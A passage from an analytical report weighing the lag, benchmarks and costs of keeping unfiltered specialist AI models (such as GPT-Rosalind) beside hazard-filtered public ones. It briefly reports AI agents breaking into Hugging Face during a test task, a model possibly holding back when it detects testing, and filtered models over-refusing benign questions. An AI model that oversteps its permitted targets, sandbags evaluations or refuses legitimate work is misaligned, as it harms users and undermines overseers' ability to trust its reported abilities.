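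Rathi and Radford think the two results are compatible. A model trained without toxic documents has still read every word that a toxic remark might contain, only in other contexts, so it has to judge how the words are used. A model trained without medicine has a much easier job, because it only has to recognize unfamiliar words and refuse when it sees them. To test this, they trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. The filtered models could separate medical from non-medical text almost as well as the unfiltered ones, and the gap closed as the models grew. But they had trouble telling kinds of medicine apart, such as neurology and infectious disease.

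That is good enough for the public model. The developer wants it to refuse dangerous virology questions, and a model unfamiliar with the whole subject learns to do so easily. But it may also refuse a student's question about flu vaccines.

The unfiltered model corresponds to the baseline in this experiment, which refused half as often after the same training. But the specialist line needs a model that can tell virology requests apart rather than refuse them all. It should explain to a vaccine researcher why her virus stock is losing strength and turn down someone who wants to make a virus spread more easily, even though both may use the same vocabulary. This is closer to the toxicity problem, where training on the bad material helped. On that evidence, the unfiltered model should be better at telling these requests apart. However, none of these studies tested this on a hazardous subject,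 and a model that recognises a malicious request may still not reliably refuse it.

Safety training is the stage where the specialist model can reuse the least of the public model's work. The public model's refusal examples teach it to avoid the filtered subject, and using them on the specialist model would suppress the ability that the developer paid to keep. The specialist model needs new examples, ideally pairs of similar requests of which only one is acceptable, written by people who know the field well enough to see the difference. Rathi and Radford expect filtering and refusal training to reinforce each other, but the specialist model has only refusal training to rely on.

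## How far behind would the specialist line fall between upgrades?

A specialist model may match the public one when it is released, but the public line keeps improving. How far the specialist line falls behind depends on how soon the developer updates it after each public upgrade and how many upgrades the developer skips.

### Following an upgrade

Some upgrades keep the base model and change only the post-training. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI's releases from o1 to the GPT-5 series worked this way. After such an upgrade, the developer can keep using the unfiltered base and only has to repeat the post-training and the release tests.

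Other upgrades replace the base model, which makes the old unfiltered base obsolete. The developer then needs a new duplicate run or a new branch, and has to repeat all of the post-training. It can't move an old branch's virology training onto the new base, because the two sets of weights don't correspond. It still has the removed text, the filter's labels and the examples that its experts wrote for the last specialist model.

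Suppose post-training takes as much compute as pretraining and the specialist work can't start until the public model is finished. On the 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier example, the specialist model would come out about 1.7 months after the public one if it needed only new post-training, 1.8 months if it also needed a 10% branch, and 3.4 months if it needed a duplicate run. Extra testing or a shortage of staff would lengthen all three delays.

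A specialist model that shares the public model's weights avoids the delay. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for approved organisations together, and upgraded both together in November 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

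### A formula for the lag

Let d be the number of months between a public release and the specialist release that matches it, and let T be the number of months before the developer replaces that specialist model. Assume that the frontier advances at a steady rate. The specialist model is d months behind on its release day, d + t months behind after t months, and d + T months behind just before its replacement arrives. The average is

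average lag = d + T/2

Suppose each specialist model comes out d = 2 months after its public counterpart and is replaced every T = 6 months. If the public model comes out in January, the specialist model follows in March and its replacement arrives in September. Between March and September, the specialist line's lag grows from 2 months to 8 and averages 5. With d = 6 and T = 12, the lag grows from 6 months to 18 and averages 12.

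This is the lag behind the frontier, and the public line also falls behind the frontier between its own releases. If the developer replaces the public model every P months, the public line trails by P/2 on average, so the specialist line trails the public line by

d + (T − P)/2

OpenAI released seven numbered models from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.6 in July 2026, according to the dates in Epoch AI's table of models, so P averaged about 1.8 months. At that pace, a specialist line with d = 2 and T = 6 would be about 4 months behind the public line and would follow only about one release in three.

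Cutting a month from d shortens the average lag by a month, but cutting a month from T shortens it by only half a month. Moving from yearly to half-yearly specialist upgrades therefore shortens the average lag by three months and doubles the number of upgrades to pay for. Starting the specialist work three months earlier shortens the lag by the same amount without adding upgrades, although it takes chips from the public model when the developer most wants them.

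### What a month is worth

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score for general ability. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The zero point is arbitrary, but in theory a 10-point gap is equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the models that took the lead and found a gain of 14 points a year from September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, to 1 September 2026. In another analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the pace rose in April 2024 from about 8 points a year to about 15.

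METR, a research organisation that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, instead measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Estimates from 2026 put the doubling time at about four months, as does Globaia's online overview of AI progress. The two measures roughly agree. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon, and at 14 points a year, a 5-point gain takes 4.3 months.

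The table converts the lags at 14 points a year and a four-month doubling time.

| Case | Moment | Months behind | Index points behind | Time horizon shorter by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| d = 2, T = 6 | At release | 2 | 2 | 1.4× |
| d = 2, T = 6 | Average | 5 | 6 | 2.4× |
| d = 2, T = 6 | Just before replacement | 8 | 9 | 4× |
| d = 6, T = 12 | At release | 6 | 7 | 2.8× |
| d = 6, T = 12 | Average | 12 | 14 | 8× |
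| d = 6, T = 12 | Just before replacement | 18 | 21 | 23× |

GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) and GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) were released five months apart and differ by about 5 points. For the slower schedule, a fair comparison is o3-pro (June 2025) and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026), which differ by 15 points. A vetted virologist on that schedule would, on average, be using something like o3-pro while anyone with a subscription could use Fable 5. If the public model had a 50% chance of finishing a 40-hour task, hers would have the same chance of finishing a 5-hour one.

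Actual progress comes in jumps, so the figures for any particular month could be well off. On Epoch AI's trend line, the next leading model would have scored 166 on 1 October 2026, with a 90% chance of landing between 163 and 172. The distance from the line to either end of that range equals three to five months of progress, so a two-month delay is hard to see in the index, while a twelve-month delay is obvious.

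The rate can also change, and it may have risen recently. Globaia, which takes its scores from Epoch AI, lists a record of 174 as of November 2026, while the trend line gives about 168 for the middle of that month. Epoch AI refits the index when it adds tests and models, so scores from different dates aren't strictly comparable. Globaia's score for the original GPT-4, for example, is four points below the one in Epoch AI's September table. But GPT-5 stays at 150 as long as Epoch AI keeps that anchor, and a rise from 150 to 174 in 15 months is about 19 points a year. At that rate, a twelve-month lag would put the specialist line 19 points behind. Before reasoning models, the pace was 6 points a year, so the same lag would have meant a 6-point gap. An upgrade schedule that a developer found tolerable in 2024 could therefore leave its specialists two or three times as far behind now.

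### Slower than the models anyone can download

Epoch AI counted 17 models that led the index between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. GPT-4 had led for 352 days before that, and no later model has led for 100. Three models took the lead in the five months after GPT-5.3 Codex, and eight did in the year after o3-pro. Epoch AI counts any increase, however small, as a change of leader, so some of these models were statistically tied with the one they replaced, and several leads would be longer under a stricter rule.

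A specialist model can be useful even if it ranks second or third. Comparing it with open-weight models is more informative, because vetted users can download those without applying to anyone.

Epoch AI measured the open-weight lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 by taking the best open-weight model available and finding the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, up from three in an earlier study that covered 2023 to October 2025. Under this method, an open-weight model has caught up if it is roughly tied with an old leader. If it has to score strictly higher, the average lag is six months. Six months is the fairer comparison here, because the formula above assumes that the specialist model fully matches the public model it follows. The average gap in ability was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points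 a year.

Lags on release day are shorter. The GitHub user yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), used a different index, from Artificial Analysis, and found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, matched GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier. That lag is comparable to d because GLM-5.2 had only just come out, whereas Epoch AI's daily average is comparable to d + T/2.

A specialist line with d = 2 and T = 6 would average five months behind the public model. It would be slightly ahead of the open-weight models for most of each cycle and behind them for the last two months. A line with d = 6 and T = 12 would start level with the open-weight models and be behind them for the rest of the year.

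Epoch AI thinks its estimate may understate the open-weight lag, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and closed developers don't always release their best models. Recent lags in single subjects are also a little longer than the general average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists 6–7 months for cybersecurity, published in October 2026, and about 7 months for reasoning about furniture assembly, published in September. This gives a slow specialist line a little more time, but not twelve months.

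Once a specialist line falls further behind the public model than the best open-weight models do, approved laboratories have gone through vetting to get a model that is worse at general work than one they could run on their own computers and train on their own data. The restriction also achieves less, because outsiders can use a model that is better at general work without applying. The specialist line's only remaining advantage is its knowledge of the filtered subject, provided the open-weight models don't have it too.

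At least one publicly available model, GLM-5.3, already has much of the security capability that a restricted model would offer. Epoch AI's researchers used it to write working one-click exploits from Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. They did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A company can do this kind of work to test its own defences without anyone's approval, so a restricted security model that is a year old would be hard to sell.

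### When an older model is good enough

The index measures general ability, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on it and still be very capable in its own subject. A specialist model can therefore be 14 points behind the public model and still answer questions about viruses better.

Compute gives a rough idea of how much lag the missing knowledge can outweigh. At fivefold growth a year, a model that is L months old had about 5^(L/12) times less training compute than a new one. If filtering causes a compute slowdown of s on the filtered subject, the older unfiltered model still predicts text on that subject better than the newer filtered one as long as

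s > 5^(L/12)

The threshold slowdown is about 2 for a lag of 5 months, 5 for 12 months and 11 for 18 months. The smaller of Rathi and Radford's slowdowns on medical text is about 30, well above all three, so the slow specialist line would stay ahead on its own subject.

The true thresholds are higher, because newer models benefit from better training methods as well as more compute. A narrower filter would also shrink the margin.

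The kind of task matters more than the exact threshold. Some questions depend on a fact that reasoning can't produce, such as which cell line a particular strain grows in or what additive keeps it stable in the freezer. For these, an unfiltered model from last year may be as useful as one from last week. Other work depends on general skill, such as planning a series of experiments, finding the error in a statistical analysis, or keeping a long automated job on track overnight. An older model is much less useful here, since one that goes off track after five hours won't finish a forty-hour job however much virology it knows.

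Retrieval may make the older specialist model unnecessary even for questions of fact, as EleutherAI's test with abstracts in the prompt suggests. Retrieval means searching a collection of documents and putting the relevant passages in the prompt. A developer could connect its newest filtered model to a library of virology papers and relax the refusals for vetted users, who would then get current reasoning together with the missing facts. This would probably fail where no single paper contains the knowledge, but the system would improve with every upgrade of the public line, while the specialist model fell further behind.

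A developer could find out which of these situations it is in by giving the same expert-written tasks to an older unfiltered model and a newer filtered one, with refusals relaxed on both. Each model would do the tasks first from memory and then with the relevant papers supplied.

| From memory | With papers supplied | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older unfiltered model wins | Older unfiltered model wins | The work needs knowledge that documents don't supply, so a lagging specialist line is still worth having |
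| Older unfiltered model wins | Newer filtered model wins | Only facts were missing, and a search tool can replace the second line |
| Newer filtered model wins | Newer filtered model wins | General ability decides the result, and lag is expensive |

The tasks would have to include long ones, because the older model looks better on short questions with known answers than it would over a week of real laboratory work.

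Another check needs no filtered model. For each benchmark in its index, Epoch AI plots an S-shaped curve that relates a model's general score to its expected result on that test. A developer could do the same for virology tasks, using several generations of unfiltered models. A lag of 6 points would mean many fewer correct answers if the curve is steep around the current frontier, but even a 14-point lag would make little difference if the curve has flattened near the top.

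Neither experiment requires a new pretraining run. A developer that starts filtering with its next model can test its current flagship as the older, unfiltered one.

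## Have specialist models kept pace with general ones so far?

As of November 2026, no developer has announced or released a series of filtered public models paired with unfiltered ones. EleutherAI and Anthropic trained such pairs for research, and Moonshot tested its restricted Kimi model against a similar unrestricted one. The evidence so far comes from other kinds of specialist model: general models with extra training in one field, restricted versions of public models, and a few models that companies pretrained largely on their own subject.

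This evidence is indirect, because in almost every case the general model was also trained on the specialist's subject, often on most of the same papers. A hazard-filtered model lacks that training, so it should have more difficulty overtaking an unfiltered specialist on the filtered subject. The record is more useful for judging how quickly general progress erases a specialist's lead and how often developers renew specialist models.

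### GPT-Rosalind from April to October 2026

GPT-Rosalind is the best-documented case because it went through three versions in six and a half months.

OpenAI launched the first version of GPT-Rosalind on 16 April for approved companies in the United States. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches AI model GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* reports that OpenAI built it on its newest internal models and tuned it for work such as planning experiments and interpreting protein sequences. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* reports the company's own test results. GPT-Rosalind scored 0.751 on BixBench, a public test of biological data analysis, while GPT-5.4, the general model of the time, scored 0.732. GPT-Rosalind also beat GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 tasks in LABBench2, which covers literature research, database searches and protocol design.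 Its biggest gain was in designing the DNA and enzymes for a cloning experiment.

A lead of 0.019 could equal a few weeks of general progress or many months. The Decoder's article doesn't settle which, because it gives GPT-5, the general model from August 2025, a score of 0.728 in its text and 0.611 in a caption. If the text is right, general models barely improved on this test between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, and the tuning added more than all those upgrades. If the caption is right, the upgrades added about six times as much as the tuning.

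On 3 June OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-Rosalind-5.5. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* (2026) describes it as combining GPT-5.5's skill at programming and using tools with stronger medicinal chemistry and genomics. OpenAI also offers free plugins that connect its models to biology databases, and anyone can use them with the ordinary models. In Buntz's *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks* (2026), Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's life-science research, said that Rosalind would bring deeper knowledge of biochemistry to the results, "but the workflows will run well with GPT-5.5".

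GPT-Rosalind-6, which reuses Astra's weights without further training, followed on 30 October. Infobae (2026) took the detail about the weights from OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). Publishing only an addendum is consistent with the lack of further training, since OpenAI had published a full system card for version 5.5, which it did train further.

OpenAI's specialist GPT-Rosalind line has at times lagged behind its general models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July and began rolling out Astra on 3 September. When it moved GPT-Rosalind out of preview on 11 September and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide, the model was still built on GPT-5.5, two numbered releases behind the public line. GPT-Rosalind-6 closed that gap on 30 October, 57 days after Astra's launch. According to Infobae, the new model is off by default in Enterprise workspaces, with a two-week preview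 for administrators. Scientists at those companies therefore had to wait until about 13 November unless an administrator turned it on early. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

Rosalind users may have missed little in biology by not having the new release. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi notes that GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on the biology tests that OpenAI ties to its "High" risk level, and made small net progress on the tests for the level above. He also worries that the model recognises when it is being tested and holds back, so its real ability could be higher. A specialist line can therefore be a release behind and still be level in its own field. It would still lack the new model's gains in general professional work, which specialists also need.

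### What tuning added and what the new base added

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 shows the effect of tuning most clearly, because OpenAI compared it with the general model it was tuned from. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same general model run with roughly ten times as much computing per answer.

| Test | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicinal chemistry | 27.5% | 25.1% | not reported |
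| Genomics analysis | 21.6% | 20.4% | not reported |
| Research tasks from scientists | 63.4% | 58.8% | not reported |
| Effects of changes to lab protocols | 63.2% | 55.8% | not reported |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 53.3% | 44.1% | 49.6% |
| Errors in published protocols | 36.4% | 37.3% | 36.7% |
| Knowledge relevant to biological weapons | 81.1% | 78.3% | 81.7% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 51.2% | 53.7% | 55.3% |
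| Picking the protein that binds | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Designing DNA sequences | 13.6% | 13.8% | 16.5% |

Tuning helped most with laboratory work. It added 7 points on predicting how a change to a protocol affects an experiment, and 9 points on finding errors in unpublished protocols. For the second test, scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 procedures they had used, changed several steps in any that came from a publication, and then added realistic mistakes. The answers depend on practical knowledge that nobody has put online. A specialist model should be hardest to replace on questions like these, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 also beat the Pro model here.

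Elsewhere the gains were small or absent. OpenAI says that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 met or exceeded GPT-5.5 on every risk evaluation except virology, but it also scored slightly lower on published protocols and DNA design. Neither difference means much. The 0.9-point gap on published protocols is one question out of 108. The Pro model beat the specialist on four of the six tests run on both, though by less than a point on two of those four. A customer without access to the specialist could therefore have made up part of the difference by paying for more computing per answer. Tuning did save computing in some subjects. On the genomics test, for example, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 used 31% fewer tokens than GPT-5.5.

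Some of the specialist's lead may come from refusing fewer questions rather than from greater knowledge. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to answer sophisticated biology questions that GPT-5.5 might refuse, and did not publish how often each model refused on these tests. If GPT-5.5 refused some of the harder questions, the score gap would overstate how much the specialist gained from its life-science data.

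In October, OpenAI compared GPT-Rosalind-6 with GPT-Rosalind-5.5. The new model had a newer base but lacked the life-science tuning. For comparison, the last column shows the gain from June's tuning.

| Test | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-6 | Gain from new base | Gain from tuning in June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicinal chemistry | 28.9% | 49.6% | 20.7 points | 2.4 points |
| Genomics analysis | 16.7% | 37.7% | 21.0 points | 1.2 points |
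| Research tasks from scientists | 44.0% | 61.3% | 17.3 points | 4.6 points |

The new base more than made up for the missing tuning. As a rough estimate, if October's gains came evenly over the 149 days between the two Rosalind releases, the June tuning equalled about 9 days of progress in genomics, 17 in medicinal chemistry and 40 on the scientists' research tasks. If tuning a model takes longer than that, customers in those subjects would do better with the next general model, provided it answers their questions.

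Those day counts are only rough, because the June and October tests differ and the published scores for the three versions can't all be compared directly. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.4% on the research tasks in June and 44.0% in October. The model was the same, so OpenAI must have changed the questions, the grading or the settings. Infobae reports that the October results come from the highest reasoning budget OpenAI tried, and that the genomics test used a different setup from the one customers get. OpenAI also replaced some of its risk tests. The June card's tests of protein binding and DNA design do not appear in the October contents, which list four new tests, including a screen for how coronaviruses enter cells.

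All of these are OpenAI's tests of its own product. Jiao told Buntz that for the June benchmarks, outside experts wrote the marking schemes, a separate group of experts checked them, and GPT-5.5 graded the answers. If GPT-5.5 gives higher marks to answers written like its own, that would help both OpenAI models against competitors, but would probably matter less when OpenAI compares its own two models. OpenAI left Anthropic's models out of its ranking on the research tasks, so the ranking cannot show whether a rival's general model was already better than the specialist.

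Small differences in test setup can also change scores as much as tuning does. On the day it released GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI lowered Astra's published score on a biology test from 61.6% to 59.2%, because the original run had web search turned on and the models it was compared with did not. The 2.4-point correction equals June's gain in medicinal chemistry.

Biology training may still matter. OpenAI added no biology data for GPT-Rosalind-6, but Astra's own training may have included a great deal of it, perhaps with material OpenAI had prepared for the earlier Rosalind models. Testing Astra with and without the kind of life-science training GPT-5.5 received would show what tuning still adds, but OpenAI has not published that comparison.

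### The price in refusals

Customers lost access to some answers when OpenAI stopped training a separate version. On the test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of questions, far fewer than Astra but about five times the 1.8% that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 refused.

This is probably because OpenAI had trained version 5.5 not to refuse advanced biology questions, which changes the weights. With identical weights, the company has to loosen Astra's refusals by other means, such as the instructions and filters around the model. On this evidence, that reduces refusals less than retraining does.

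The refusals also make it hard to tell whether GPT-Rosalind-6 knows more than its predecessor here. It scored 78.3% when OpenAI counted refusals as wrong, and 85.0% when OpenAI counted them as right to estimate the ability that safety training might be hiding. In June, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 81.1% on what appears to be the same test. The older model might therefore still be more useful to a biosecurity team whose questions are near the limit of what the models will answer, even though the newer one is far better at chemistry and genomics. The comparison is only suggestive, since OpenAI's scoring may have changed.

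### Other restricted models on a shared base

OpenAI and Anthropic have both built restricted models for security work, and none of the published descriptions mentions a second pretraining run.

| Restricted model | Public counterpart | What the developer changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | GPT-5.4 | fine-tuned it for defensive security work |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | trained it on life-science data and to refuse less |
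| Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Fable 5 | set different safeguards on the same model |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | GPT-6 Astra | changed what it answers and who may use it |
| GPT-6 Cyber | GPT-6 Astra | trained it for authorised vulnerability research |

GPT-5.4-Cyber appeared two days before the first GPT-Rosalind. According to the Indian Express, GPT-5.4-Cyber is a version of OpenAI's flagship fine-tuned for defence, and it followed Anthropic's announcement of Mythos. Fine-tuning lets a developer respond to a competitor quickly, whereas a duplicate pretraining run would have occupied a large cluster for weeks before post-training could start.

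OpenAI still gave GPT-6 Cyber extra training, but the training that Riley describes is for behaviour. Astra could already hack, so security customers needed a version they could trust with that ability. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while working on an assigned task in a test environment. OpenAI then trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the targets that a researcher has permission to attack, and based its launch safety test on the Hugging Face incident.

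Anthropic's Mythos 5 can't fall behind Fable 5 in ability, because the two are the same underlying model.

Making a version without refusals is also part of ordinary release testing. SecureBio, an outside group that measures what models know about dangerous biology, had a "railfree" copy of GPT-5.6 Sol before the launch, according to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. In such a copy, the developer turns off the filters around the model, and the model itself shows none of the refusals it would normally learn in safety training. A developer that makes this copy for testers at each release has already done much of the technical work for a specialist version. It still has to teach that version to refuse plainly malicious requests and find customers it can trust.

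### The older record in finance and medicine

The closest precedent for a separately pretrained specialist is BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model that the financial data company Bloomberg trained from scratch on a corpus that was slightly over half financial text (Wu, Irsoy and colleagues, *BloombergGPT*, 2023). On financial tasks it beat the open general models in the paper's comparison, and it stayed competitive on general tasks. But OpenAI had released GPT-4 about two weeks before the paper came out in March 2023.

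In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on some of the tasks used to evaluate BloombergGPT. With no special training in finance, GPT-4 did better than BloombergGPT at judging the sentiment of financial news and at answering questions that required calculations from company reports. BloombergGPT was slightly better at identifying names of people and organisations.

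BloombergGPT's apparent defeat by GPT-4 is weak evidence against specialist pretraining, because the two models were very different in scale. BloombergGPT trained on 569 billion tokens, which takes about 1.7×10^23 FLOP at six FLOP per parameter per token. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at about 2×10^25 FLOP, roughly a hundred times more. BloombergGPT was therefore much closer to the small unfiltered model with 1% of the public run's compute than to a duplicate run. It also had little information that GPT-4 lacked, since GPT-4 had presumably trained on plenty of public financial news. A duplicate run would have as much compute as the public model, and it would also have more information about any subject missing from the public model's training data.

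Medicine gives a longer series of comparisons, in which the lead changed hands several times. Google made Med-PaLM by adapting its general model, Flan-PaLM, to medical questions. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, Flan-PaLM scored 67.6% and Med-PaLM 67.2%, but Med-PaLM did better on longer answers. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal et al., 2023) reports that doctors judged 92.6% of Med-PaLM's answers to agree with the scientific consensus, against 61.9% of Flan-PaLM's. The tuning improved the model's answers by making better use of the knowledge it already had.

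Med-PaLM 2 reached 86.5% on MedQA later in 2023. Google credited a better general base model, PaLM 2, along with medical fine-tuning and new prompting methods. Then, in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft tested GPT-4 without any medical fine-tuning, changing only how they prompted it. Their method looked up similar questions with worked answers, had the model reason step by step, and combined several answers with the options in shuffled order. GPT-4 scored 90.2%, an error rate 27% lower than that of the best specialist model.

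The general model's lead did not last. In 2024 Google reported 91.1% for Med-Gemini, which it had fine-tuned for medicine from its newer Gemini models and given web search. Med-PaLM 2 and Med-Gemini each took the lead when built on a newer general model. Google kept the benefit of Med-PaLM's specialist work only by repeating it on each new generation, as the developer of a specialist virology line would have to. By then the exam could barely separate the models, since differences in prompts alone could produce a 0.9-point gap between scores near the maximum.

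### Overtaken by general models, or cheaper to share?

This record may show that general progress overtakes specialist training, so developers have stopped training specialist models. It may instead show that developers share weights because it is cheap and quick, and that a serious specialist effort would still outperform the general model. The evidence for the first reading is strongest where the general model has plenty of material on the subject and the specialist's advantage is a few points gained from tuning.

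In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its latest general models matched or beat specialised protein models on most of its computer tests, using only reasoning and ordinary programming. Researchers could change the task by changing the prompt, for example to specify where a small protein should attach to its target and how many coils it should contain. A specialised model may need new software or more training to accept such a request. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to five targets.

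OpenAI has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the laboratory result depended partly on specialised models, which helped supply sequences and choose candidates for testing. The general models were also clearly worse at predicting a complete protein structure. It is reasonable that specialised models still lead there, because they learn from large sets of measured protein shapes, which general models see less of in their ordinary training.

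The second reading explains the timing and form of the products better. OpenAI still trains GPT-6 Cyber separately, so it hasn't decided that extra training is useless. It seems to do extra training where customers need different behaviour, and to skip it where the next general model will bring a larger gain in a few months. If so, the two readings mostly agree. Sharing weights is the economical choice because general models improve so fast, and it would become less attractive if their progress slowed.

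Neither reading applies directly to a subject that has been filtered out of the base model's training data. When OpenAI moved GPT-Rosalind from GPT-5.5 to Astra, the new base already had knowledge of chemistry and genomics, but a filtered base would not have the same knowledge of virology. Training on neighbouring subjects would probably not fill the gap, since the extra life-science data in GPT-Rosalind-5.5 did not help it with virology troubleshooting. If the public models were filtered, a specialist model would need the specialist training that OpenAI skipped for GPT-Rosalind-6.

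The Rosalind dates also suggest that the two-month delay in the lag examples is optimistic. GPT-Rosalind-6 needed no training, yet OpenAI released it 57 days after Astra. Suppose testing, safeguards and approvals took up those 57 days and couldn't overlap with training. On the 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier example, a specialist model that needed only its own post-training would then come out about three and a half months after the public one. A model that needed a duplicate run would come out more than five months after it. OpenAI may have had other priorities that autumn, and Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5 together. But if Anthropic had trained those two models separately, it would have had to finish two rounds of post-training and two sets of release tests first.

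## Who would use a separate unfiltered line, and who would pay for it?

After training a separate specialist line, the developer still has to pay to run servers for it, test each release and guard its weights. Most of these costs are the same whether fifty laboratories use the model or five thousand.

### Servers for a small audience

To generate each token, a group of chips reads the model's weights from memory. This takes about as long for one request as for dozens, so developers process many requests together in a batch to spread the cost. A model with few users runs small batches, so each answer costs more.

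One copy of the model also needs a minimum number of chips. A model with 3 trillion parameters, roughly the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, takes up about 3 terabytes at one byte per parameter. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone fill 38 chips. Conversations in progress need memory too, so 64 chips is a reasonable guess. At $2 per GPU-hour, that copy costs $128 an hour, or about $1.1 million a year, even if nobody uses it.

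OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, gives a price of $75 per million output tokens for GPT-Rosalind-6, so a copy covers its $128 hourly cost by generating 1.7 million tokens an hour. That is about ten jobs running day and night at 50 tokens a second each. If scientists use it only 50 hours a week, they need to run about 32 jobs at once to cover the same cost. A few busy laboratories could do that, so idle servers are only a minor problem.

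Dividing users between two models still wastes capacity, because small groups have less predictable demand. If jobs start independently and n of them are running on average, the number typically swings by about √n. To leave room for swings three times that size, a developer needs 10,300 slots for a public model averaging 10,000 jobs, which is 3% above the average, and 40 slots for a specialist model averaging 25 jobs, which is 60% above.

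Real demand can be far more uneven than that. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, PerturbAI and Scripps Research used about 2,000 agents running on GPT-Rosalind to analyse data from roughly 8 million mouse brain cells in 32 minutes. If one copy can handle 100 jobs at once, the work needs 20 copies, or 1,280 chips. Keeping those chips ready all year for the specialist line alone would cost $22 million. If the two products share weights, the developer can batch their requests together and handle the burst on the public model's much larger fleet. The adapters and removable modules that Roland and colleagues tested keep much of this advantage, since one large base model serves everyone.

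OpenAI charges 10% more for processing in a particular region, and the same for servers that meet FedRAMP, the US government's security standard for cloud services. These separate services probably have many more users than a specialist line would, so 10% would likely be too low for it.

### Testing it and guarding it

Even a variant with no new training needs its own tests. OpenAI's addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6 covers eight tests of biological and chemical risk and has sections on cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A separately trained model would need more tests.

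Nobody publishes the cost of such testing, so the calculation below assumes $10 million a year for a separate line. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models from many companies, will receive about the same amount in total for 2026, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

The cost of protecting the weights is harder to estimate. Because the specialist weights contain the knowledge the filter removed, the developer would want to keep fewer copies in fewer places and give fewer staff access to them. That would make it harder to run spare copies at several sites and to serve foreign customers who want their data processed in their own countries.

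The extra cost depends on how well the developer already guards its public model. Infobae reports that OpenAI treats both GPT-Rosalind-6 and Astra as "critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level in its risk framework. A company that already protects its public weights to that standard would pay mainly to extend that protection to a second set.

### The break-even payment

The simplest test of whether vetted users could support the line is

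break-even payment = yearly cost of the line ÷ number of vetted organisations

The table is based on 200 organisations, which is a guess, and one upgrade a year. It uses $400 million for a pretraining run, within the earlier range of $250–670 million, and the same amount for post-training, which is an assumption. A separate line keeps four copies running. The figures for testing, security and vetting are also assumptions.

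| Yearly cost, in millions | Duplicate run | 10% branch | Shared weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | $400 | $40 | $0 |
| Post-training | $400 | $400 | $0 |
| Minimum servers | $5 | $5 | $0 |
| Testing | $10 | $10 | $5 |
| Weight security | $10 | $10 | $0 |
| Vetting, monitoring and support | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Total | $835 | $475 | $15 |
| Per organisation | $4.2 | $2.4 | $0.075 |

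Training accounts for almost all of the cost of a separate line, so the guesses about servers and security hardly affect the cost per organisation, while the assumption about post-training matters far more. If the developer could copy most of the public model's post-training and pay only a tenth as much for it, the duplicate run would cost $2.4 million per organisation and the branch about $575,000. Each further upgrade that repeats the full post-training adds $2 million per organisation. If post-training still costs as much as pretraining, the duplicate run costs $2.7 million per organisation at the low end of the pretraining range and $6.9 million at the high end.

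If each agent in the mouse-brain analysis wrote 50 tokens a second throughout, the job produced 192 million tokens, which would cost $14,400 at GPT-Rosalind-6's price. Ignoring the cost of serving the model, an organisation would have to run about 290 such jobs a year to pay its share of a duplicate run, or 165 to pay its share of a branch. A large drug company might run that many, but a university virology group or a public health laboratory would not.

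The number of customers matters as much as their budgets. If half of the 200 organisations refuse to pay their $4.2 million share, the others will owe $8.4 million each, and some of them will leave too.

### What approved users pay now

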